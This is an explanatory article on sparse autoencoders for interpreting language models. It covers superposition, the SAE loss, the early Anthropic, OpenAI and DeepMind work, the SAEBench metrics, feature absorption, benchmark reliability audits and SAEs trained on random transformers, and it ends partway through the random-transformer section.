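# How benchmarking exposed weaknesses of sparse autoencoders

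## What is a sparse autoencoder, and who first championed it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a language model into parts that people can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they combine to produce its output. A few teams, most of them inside AI companies, made SAEs popular in 2023 and 2024. Many of the benchmarks and comparisons with simpler methods that followed were unfavourable, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

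### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early SAE work, the main activation has 512 entries, so it is a point in 512-dimensional space. In some layers, every entry is the output of one artificial neuron. The obvious way to interpret such a layer is to take one neuron at a time, collect the text that activates it, and note what that text has in common.

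A single neuron often responds to inputs that have nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an older example from Inception v1, an image classifier, in which one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

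Most SAE work starts from an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard. They assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation reaches along that direction. They also suppose that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active concept looks like slight activity in many others, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

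Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to fit five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network fitted in four of them as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it fitted in all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. With fewer neurons than concepts, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks, and recent work has reopened the question.

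If the hypothesis is right, researchers who want to interpret a model have to find directions without knowing in advance what they represent or how many there are. Mathematicians and neuroscientists have long studied this problem as sparse dictionary learning: given many vectors, find a set of directions such that each vector is the sum of only a few of them. Solving it exactly is computationally intractable at scale, but an SAE approximates the solution with much less compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to more powerful methods because SAEs could handle very large datasets (the team used 8 billion activations), and because the team worried that a stronger method might find structure in the activations that the language model itself could not use.

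### Encoder, decoder and loss

The SAE takes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, expands it into a longer vector $z$ of $m$ numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of weights with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the $m$ entries of $z$ is the value of one latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. The second line is the decoder. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and each column is the direction for one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a fixed list of $d$ offsets, $b_{\text{dec}}$.

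Early papers call these units "features" and use the same word for the concepts researchers hope to find. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the units "latents" to avoid assuming that they match those concepts.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

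The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ across all dimensions. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the L1 norm $\|z\|_1$ multiplied by $\lambda$, a positive weight that the researcher chooses. The L1 norm here is just the sum of the latent values, because none of them can be negative. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

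Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a token, low. But L0 is a count, which changes in jumps, and ordinary training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so they penalize the L1 norm instead. The network could lower this penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every direction to match, so researchers usually fix each direction at length one.

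*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still gives this two-part loss as the common form, although many later designs enforce sparsity in other ways.

An example in two dimensions makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose that an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no offsets, and a penalty weight of 0.1. The activation is (1.2, 1.6). Two different settings of the latents rebuild it exactly:

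| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 2.8 | 0.28 |
| One latent | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 × 2.0 | 0.20 |

The single latent has the lower loss, so training moves towards it. The encoder has to learn to activate only that latent. If its weights just measured how far the activation reaches along each direction, all three latents would switch on, at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the reconstruction would be twice the size of the original.

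Even the exact answer does not quite minimize the loss. Lowering the third latent from 2.0 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, which reduces the loss to 0.1975. The L1 penalty therefore pulls every active latent somewhat below its proper value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest latents on each token, with *k* set in advance.

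The loss rewards only a close reconstruction from few latents, so researchers have to check after training whether the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for anything a person would recognise.

### Reading latents, and the older methods

The usual check begins with the text on which a latent is most active. An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers use a language model for much of this work, a procedure known as automated interpretability. The language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

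*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists results for the first five latents in one layer, in arbitrary order. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one that the language model described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

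A second way to check a latent's description is steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The researcher sets one SAE latent to a high or low value and checks whether the output changes as expected from the description.

Before SAEs, researchers were already steering models by adding directions called "steering vectors" to their activations. They also had linear probes, which are simple classifiers for a single concept. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign that the concept is present. It learns its weights from examples that someone has to label, such as messages marked as harmful or harmless. Much of the appeal of SAEs was that they need no labels and no concept chosen beforehand.

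A common measure of a probe, or of any classifier, is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A probe for harmful messages with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks the harmful message above the harmless one in nine out of ten pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0. Probes and steering vectors take little compute, whereas SAEs can take a great deal and be difficult to train, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged. The older methods are therefore natural baselines, the simpler methods that a new one should beat on the same task.

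### The teams that promoted the method

Researchers had used sparse autoencoders on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent single words) years before 2023, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2018 precedent for whole sentences. The idea of using them to address superposition in language models came from outside the large companies. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credited it to interim reports by Lee Sharkey and co-workers, and said their own team had been exploring it as one of several approaches.

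Sharkey also co-wrote the Cunningham paper with four others. It came out in September 2023. The team was affiliated with EleutherAI, an open research collective; MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M.

Their latents got higher automated interpretability scores than the model's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead narrowed in deeper layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and there was hardly any improvement in the last layer. The team also had the model complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ..." while they overwrote its latents with values from a version of the sentence with another name.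 This moved the model's predictions to the new name with fewer changes than the same procedure needed with PCA directions. They concluded that "a scalable, unsupervised method" could resolve superposition and might lead to more transparent and more steerable models.

Anthropic's paper, which had 24 authors, followed on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE that split this layer into 4,096 latents. One latent they highlighted responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. They acknowledged that they had picked such cases because they were easy to analyse.

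To assess typical latents, one author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but latents also did better than neurons on two automated tests. In one, a language model used descriptions of the latents and neurons to predict which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

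Both 2023 papers based their case for interpretability on comparisons with neurons or with other directions that had not been trained on labels. These comparisons suited the authors' question, which was whether there was a better unit than the neuron. Bricken and colleagues also reported that they had spent some time looking for an easily computed measure of whether an SAE was working, but had not found a satisfactory one.

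In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method at a larger scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The paper had 26 authors, all at Anthropic, and Hoagy Cunningham was now among them. They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they did not activate on any token in a sample of 10 million.

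One live latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on computer functions that add numbers. When the team turned it up, Claude treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and gave the answer 3.

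The paper claimed that SAEs could find interpretable latents in large models and that researchers could use these latents to steer the models. It also reported latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias and dangerous content, which connected the method directly to AI safety. Its authors cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of such latents, since a model can have a latent for lying without lying. They also said they lacked rigorous ways to test whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computation.

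In June 2024, Gao and eight colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment Interpretability team reported training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Changes to the training recipe kept the share of dead latents to 7%. They claimed that reconstruction improved smoothly and predictably with size, and that larger SAEs generally did better on their other measures too.

For one of those measures, the team collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, and looked for the single latent that did best on each. The best latents beat the best single coordinates of the raw activation, but a linear probe, which can use all the coordinates at once, is a stronger baseline. The team also reported that when they ran GPT-4 on reconstructions in place of its real activations, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

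Outsiders could not do much with SAEs for Claude or GPT-4, because the models were closed. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and covered every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. The work took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which few university groups could have paid for. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a successor that Google has since released for the whole Gemma 3 family.

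Lieberum and colleagues hoped that, if the approach succeeded, SAEs could be used to detect and fix hallucinations, explain and debug unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. But they called SAEs "still an immature technique". They wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents, and they listed applying SAEs productively to real-world tasks as an open problem.

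## What did SAEBench show about the usual measures of quality?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. Developers of new SAE designs instead competed on how closely a design reconstructed activations at a given L0. By December 2024 they had published at least nine alternatives to the original design, and had supported most of them mainly with better reconstruction at the same L0. They were using reconstruction as a proxy metric, an easily computed stand-in for usefulness. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better reconstruction predicted better results on other tests. It did not do so reliably, and the design that did best on most of the other tests was only middling at reconstruction.

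### Loss recovered

The simplest measure of reconstruction is the squared error from the training loss. It counts every error equally, whether or not the language model uses that part of the activation. Researchers therefore prefer to look at what the error does to the model's predictions. They start from the model's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. They measure it three times: with the original activation ($H_{\text{orig}}$), with the SAE's reconstruction in its place ($H^*$), and with zeros in its place ($H_0$). The score is

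$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the original, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros. Suppose that the loss is 2.5 with the original activation, 2.8 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros. The score is then (2.8 − 10.0) / (2.5 − 10.0), or 0.96. This overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because zeroing a whole activation damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. A rise in the loss from 2.5 to 2.8 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a quarter less probability than it did with the original activation.

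An SAE can score perfectly on loss recovered and L0 and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary SAE that has infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could have a separate latent for every activation the model might ever produce, with a direction that points exactly at that activation. Each token would then activate one latent, and the reconstruction would be exact, so the SAE would have the best possible loss recovered at the lowest useful L0. But it would be a lookup table, in which the latent for a word in one sentence had nothing to do with the latent for the same word in the next. A researcher would learn nothing about what the two have in common.

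### Two earlier tests with known answers

Before SAEBench, two teams had tried to get round the missing list by working in settings where they knew some of the concepts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied one task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone, and the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three facts: which name appears once, which name appears twice, and which of the two comes first. The team used labelled examples to compute a direction for each possible value of each fact. The direction for "Mary is the answer" was the average activation on all sentences where Mary is the answer minus the average over the whole dataset.

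These labelled directions set a high standard. Three were enough to approximate an activation well, and swapping one for another changed the model's prediction in the intended way more than 80% of the time. The team then trained SAEs on the same sentences. Many of the latents had clear interpretations, but editing a fact meant changing more of them, and the edits worked less well. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, an edit often took 32 or more changes, which sometimes meant replacing almost the whole reconstruction. These SAEs gave no better control than SAEs with randomly fixed directions, although the random ones had the advantage of training on the task's own sentences.

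Makelov and colleagues also described two faults. The first appeared in a part of the model where both names affected the answer about equally. The SAEs found many latents for the name that appears once but few for the repeated name, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the team shrank the directions for the other name, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated one. The second fault was that a concept with only two values, such as which name comes first, could split into many latents with no clear meaning. The team had not tuned its SAEs exhaustively, and the evidence comes from one narrow task in a small model.

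In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models trained only on lists of moves in chess or Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from these models' activations, so the board provides a known list of concepts. Chess has 768 of them, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

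One score, coverage, averages the F1 scores of the latents that best detect each fact about the board. F1 combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present), and it is high only if both are high. The other score, board reconstruction, uses only the latents with a precision of at least 95% on 1,000 games to fill in the board in 1,000 other games. The team used these scores to show that a new training method, p-annealing, did about as well as a design that needs more computing power. P-annealing gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a true count of active latents. The team acknowledged that its scores depend on which concepts the researchers thought to include. The scores also cannot be applied to ordinary text, where there is no board to check against.

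### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., September 2024) described a fault that reconstruction scores cannot reveal, because the sparsity objective itself produces it. In one example, from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score on that task is 0.81, but it is inactive on the token "short". Latent 1085 activates on that token instead, and also on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

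The team checked whether latent 1085 encoded the spelling of "short" as well as its meaning. They asked the model for the word's first letter and set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other. They then used a linear probe to find the "starts with S" direction, removed it from latent 1085, and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, so the latent for "short" had absorbed the more general concept of starting with S.

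Absorption makes an SAE sparser because the word "short" always starts with S. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", each of length one and at right angles, and suppose that the activation on "short" is $p + s$. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept needs both, each with a value of 1, so L0 on this token is 2 and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. An SAE can instead represent "short" with a single latent that points along $p + s$. If its direction has length one, this latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as exact, but L0 is 1 and the L1 penalty is proportional to 1.41. Subtracting the "short" direction from the encoder weights of the general "starts with S" latent keeps that latent inactive on "short". It then has a value of 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

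Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in a toy experiment with four concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one concept could occur only alongside a broader one, the latent for the broader concept stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in such a hierarchy.

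They then tested hundreds of SAEs on all 26 first letters and found absorption in every SAE. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. No SAE's letter latents matched the linear probes. The measured rates are probably too low, because they counted only cases in which the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated.

Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which one latent responds to a capital L and another to a lowercase one. A researcher can find both halves of a split and add them together. With absorption, someone who reads the passages on which latent 6510 is most active will label it correctly but never see the S-words on which it fails to activate. Missing a few S-words does no harm, but a latent for deceptive behaviour with similar gaps would be a poor way to detect it.

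### The eight metrics

The SAEBench team released a beta version in December 2024 and presented the final one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same text in the same order, so that differences in score would come from the designs and not from the training data. The seven were:

- ReLU, the original design with an L1 penalty;
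- TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each token;
- BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across many tokens;
- JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold;
- Gated, which separates the choice of active latents from the calculation of their values;
- p-annealing, from the board-game study;
- Matryoshka, which trains several SAEs of increasing size inside one another.

*SAEBench* tested each design at three sizes, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and at a range of L0 values from about 20 upwards. The SAEs worked on a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Experiments on the smaller sizes are cheap. Adam Karvonen wrote in a comment on the *SAEBench* announcement that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens costs about one dollar.

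The eight metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Running the model on reconstructions and comparing its predictions with the originals |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Having a language model describe a latent, then predict which of 14 passages activate it |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Training a classifier on the one, two or five latents that best separate two kinds of text |
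| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Measuring how much of a first-letter concept comes from latents other than the main ones |
| Separating concepts | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroing latents to remove an unwanted concept from a biased classifier |
| Separating concepts | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroing the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checking that only the probe for that class gets worse |
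| Separating concepts | Unlearning | Suppressing latents for hazardous biology and checking that other knowledge survives, as Farrell and colleagues had done |
| Separating concepts | RAVEL | Changing one fact about a city or a person through the latents and checking that other facts stay the same |

Some of these scores need careful interpretation. In automated interpretability, ten of the 14 passages are random text. If none of the ten activated the latent, a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time. Sparse probing covers 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, the profession in a short biography, or the topic of a news article, but these tasks come from only five datasets.

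SCR is the most elaborate of the eight. It automates a procedure in which a person looks through the latents and removes the ones that should not matter. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses:

1. The researchers build a biased training set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They also build a balanced test set with all four combinations.
2. They train a linear classifier on the biased set to tell professors from nurses. It learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
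3. They train a second probe to detect gender, and use it to rank the SAE's latents by how much each one contributes to that judgement.
4. They set the top-ranked latents to zero, usually 20 of them in the main results, and run the biased classifier again.
5. They measure how accurately it now recognises professions in the balanced set.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

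$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the latents are set to zero, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If these accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the score is 0.5. An SAE scores well if a few of its latents hold most of the information about gender and little about profession.

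### How the rankings changed

At an L0 below 100, the ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Most of the gaps closed at an L0 between 100 and 500. If reconstruction were a good proxy for quality, the ranking should have been similar on the other metrics.

ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. However, ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 gave the best results when a classifier could use only one latent. The usual measures and the new metrics did not rank the other designs in the same order. For example, Gated SAEs had better loss recovered than p-annealing SAEs but consistently more absorption. In a March 2025 update to the release post, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that the designs whose inventors had concentrated on reconstruction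 were often hard to tell apart on the new metrics.

The Matryoshka SAE was the clearest case where loss recovered failed to predict performance on other metrics. It ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered, but in the usual L0 range it was best or close to best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. SAEBench reported that it led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption.

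Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, took the name from Russian nesting dolls. They choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full number of latents. The SAE must reconstruct the activation from its first $m_1$ latents alone, then from its first $m_2$, and so on. Training adds up the errors:

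$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. Versions that do not fix the number of active latents directly add a sparsity penalty at each size.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. The first group has to reconstruct the activation on "short" without the later latent, so the "starts with S" latent has to be active on that word too. Switching it off would make the full SAE sparser but increase the error in the smallest one. The extra constraints also explain why a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs slightly worse overall.

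Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others above an L0 of 200, and their lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. The SAEBench team suspected that such a small model represents professions and other tested concepts only weakly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training also does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same useful latents.

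### Size, sparsity and a reversed finding

Gao and colleagues had found that larger SAEs generally did better, but Karvonen and colleagues confirmed this for only some metrics. As they increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR with a fixed number of zeroed latents got worse for most designs, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which use the JumpReLU design, showed a similar pattern. Going from 16,000 to a million latents improved their reconstruction and descriptions but worsened their absorption, SCR and TPP.

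The team repeated the SCR test with between 5 and 500 latents, to check whether larger SAEs had scored worse only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a large SAE, so zeroing them does less. Most designs still scored worse as they grew. The team thinks the likelier cause is that concepts split into ever narrower latents, so that no small group holds the whole concept. However, they trained all sizes on the same number of tokens, and the larger SAEs might have gained more from longer training.

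The best L0 also depended on the task. People generally find latents easier to interpret at a low L0, but reconstruction improves as L0 rises. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, while most researchers use 20 to 200. The team suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. They declined to combine the eight metrics into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

In SAEBench's final results, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design, which reversed a finding from the beta version. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues had reported much more absorption in the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs than in ReLU, which suggested that better reconstruction could come with worse absorption. The result changed when the team retrained the ReLU SAEs with a better recipe. The team concluded that the first batch had probably looked good because so many of its latents were dead.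 The final results still show that reconstruction is an unreliable guide to quality, but not that switching to the newer designs made absorption worse.

### What the SAEs were up against

Most of SAEBench compares SAEs with other SAEs, so its results are mainly evidence against the proxy metrics and the way researchers had been choosing between designs. Judging whether even the best SAE is worth using requires a comparison with other methods.

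SAEBench contains a few such comparisons, with mixed results. It reports that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but its appendix gives a figure for only one stronger method, a supervised one that learns its own directions and scored 0.87 on RAVEL. A Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents averaged 0.71 over five runs of the same test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

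SCR's formula includes a supervised standard, so a score of 1 means matching a probe trained on the intended concept. Zeroing 10 latents in the same Gemma Scope SAE gave a score of only about 0.17, and zeroing 500 gave about 0.35.

On sparse probing, every SAE did significantly better than the baseline. The baseline, a classifier limited to individual entries of the raw activation, reached an accuracy of 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin measured 0.72 for one latent and 0.85 for five from the Gemma Scope SAE at that layer. The latents of Gemma Scope SAEs also got higher automated interpretability scores than neurons, raw activation entries or directions from principal component analysis.

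Like the comparisons in the 2023 papers, these results support the claim that latents are better units than neurons, but they do not show that an SAE beats a linear probe. In a separate experiment on the larger Pythia-1B, SAEBench reported that probes on the whole activation reached 94% on the sparse probing tasks.

### Checks on the benchmark itself

SAEBench showed that its metrics disagreed but not which was right, because it had no list of true concepts to check them against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provided such a list by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. As in language, some concepts were much more common than others, some tended to occur together, and many formed hierarchies, as "golden retriever" does with "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and compared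 the results with the known directions.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true concepts best despite poor reconstruction, as SAEBench suggested. Their latents reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the same artificial data. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true concepts poorly. When the researchers squeezed the concepts into fewer dimensions, so that the concepts interfered with one another more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match with the true concepts got worse.

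This is more direct evidence against the proxy than anything in SAEBench, because the right answers are known. However, the data is artificial, and the authors acknowledge that they had to guess how many concepts a real model has and how those concepts are related. The poor recovery is harder to excuse, because SAEs assume that concepts are directions, and this data was built so that they were.

David Chanin, who had helped to write SAEBench, published an audit of six of its metrics in May 2026, including a later version of sparse probing. He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, followed scores over the course of training, and used the artificial data to see whether better SAEs really scored higher. SCR and TPP failed badly:

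- **Repeat runs.** On TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each gave a reliable result. The average score was only 0.094.
- **Training.** With 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.
- **Known answers.** Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions. On SCR with 10 latents, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP with 10 latents had almost no relation to the match at all.

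Chanin recommended that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP. This weakens SAEBench's findings about separating concepts, since the two metrics supplied part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs and against larger SAEs. Absorption, RAVEL and the artificial data still support the Matryoshka design. The case against larger SAEs now rests more heavily on absorption, a metric the audit left out because it measures one specific fault.

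Comparisons between very different designs are also more reliable than comparisons between similar ones. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the rankings from different metrics agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average correlation was 0.08. On several metrics, including TPP with 20 latents, a different SAE scored best with each of three training seeds. A developer who tests a small improvement only once could easily mistake noise for a real difference.

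Other researchers have proposed further benchmarks, such as *CE-Bench* (2025) for interpretability. Within SAEBench, the most reliable alternative Chanin found was the later version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. But no metric separated SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error, so developers who need a stable metric to compete on still have a reason to use it.

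## Do the latents describe the trained model?

A latent that is active only on legal citations is easy to describe, but this may be due to the text rather than anything the model learned about law. Scores from a fully trained model cannot separate these explanations, so researchers need a control experiment that compares them with scores from a model that has learned nothing, keeping everything else the same. If latents from the trained model score 0.80 on automated interpretability and latents from the control score 0.78, the 0.80 is very weak evidence that the SAE has found the trained model's concepts. Equal scores would not prove that the two sets of latents are alike, because very different latents can be equally easy to describe.

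### SAEs on random transformers

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models in this state and on ordinary trained ones. The team, at the University of Bristol, used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

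- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the matrix it belonged to;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model);
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

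For each SAE, the team sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. The team then gave the Llama model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The team scored these judgements by AUROC.

Trained and random models scored similarly at every model size, and both scored far from the noise control. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces) were also broadly similar. The result held when the team used ten times more training text on two of the models, and when they changed the number of latents. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's latents became harder to describe in the later layers.

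The latents suggest why the random models did so well. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 12 was active on the word "small" and another in layer 24 on "tasks". A third, in layer 28, was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A random network has not learned what "tasks" means, but the word enters it as the same vector every time, and the random layers do not erase that consistency. An SAE can therefore give the word its own latent, and a language model can easily describe a latent that responds to one word. In the noise control, the word no longer enters as the same vector every time.

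Heap and colleagues then looked for a measure that would separate the models. They took the passages on which a latent was most active and computed $p_t$, the share of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

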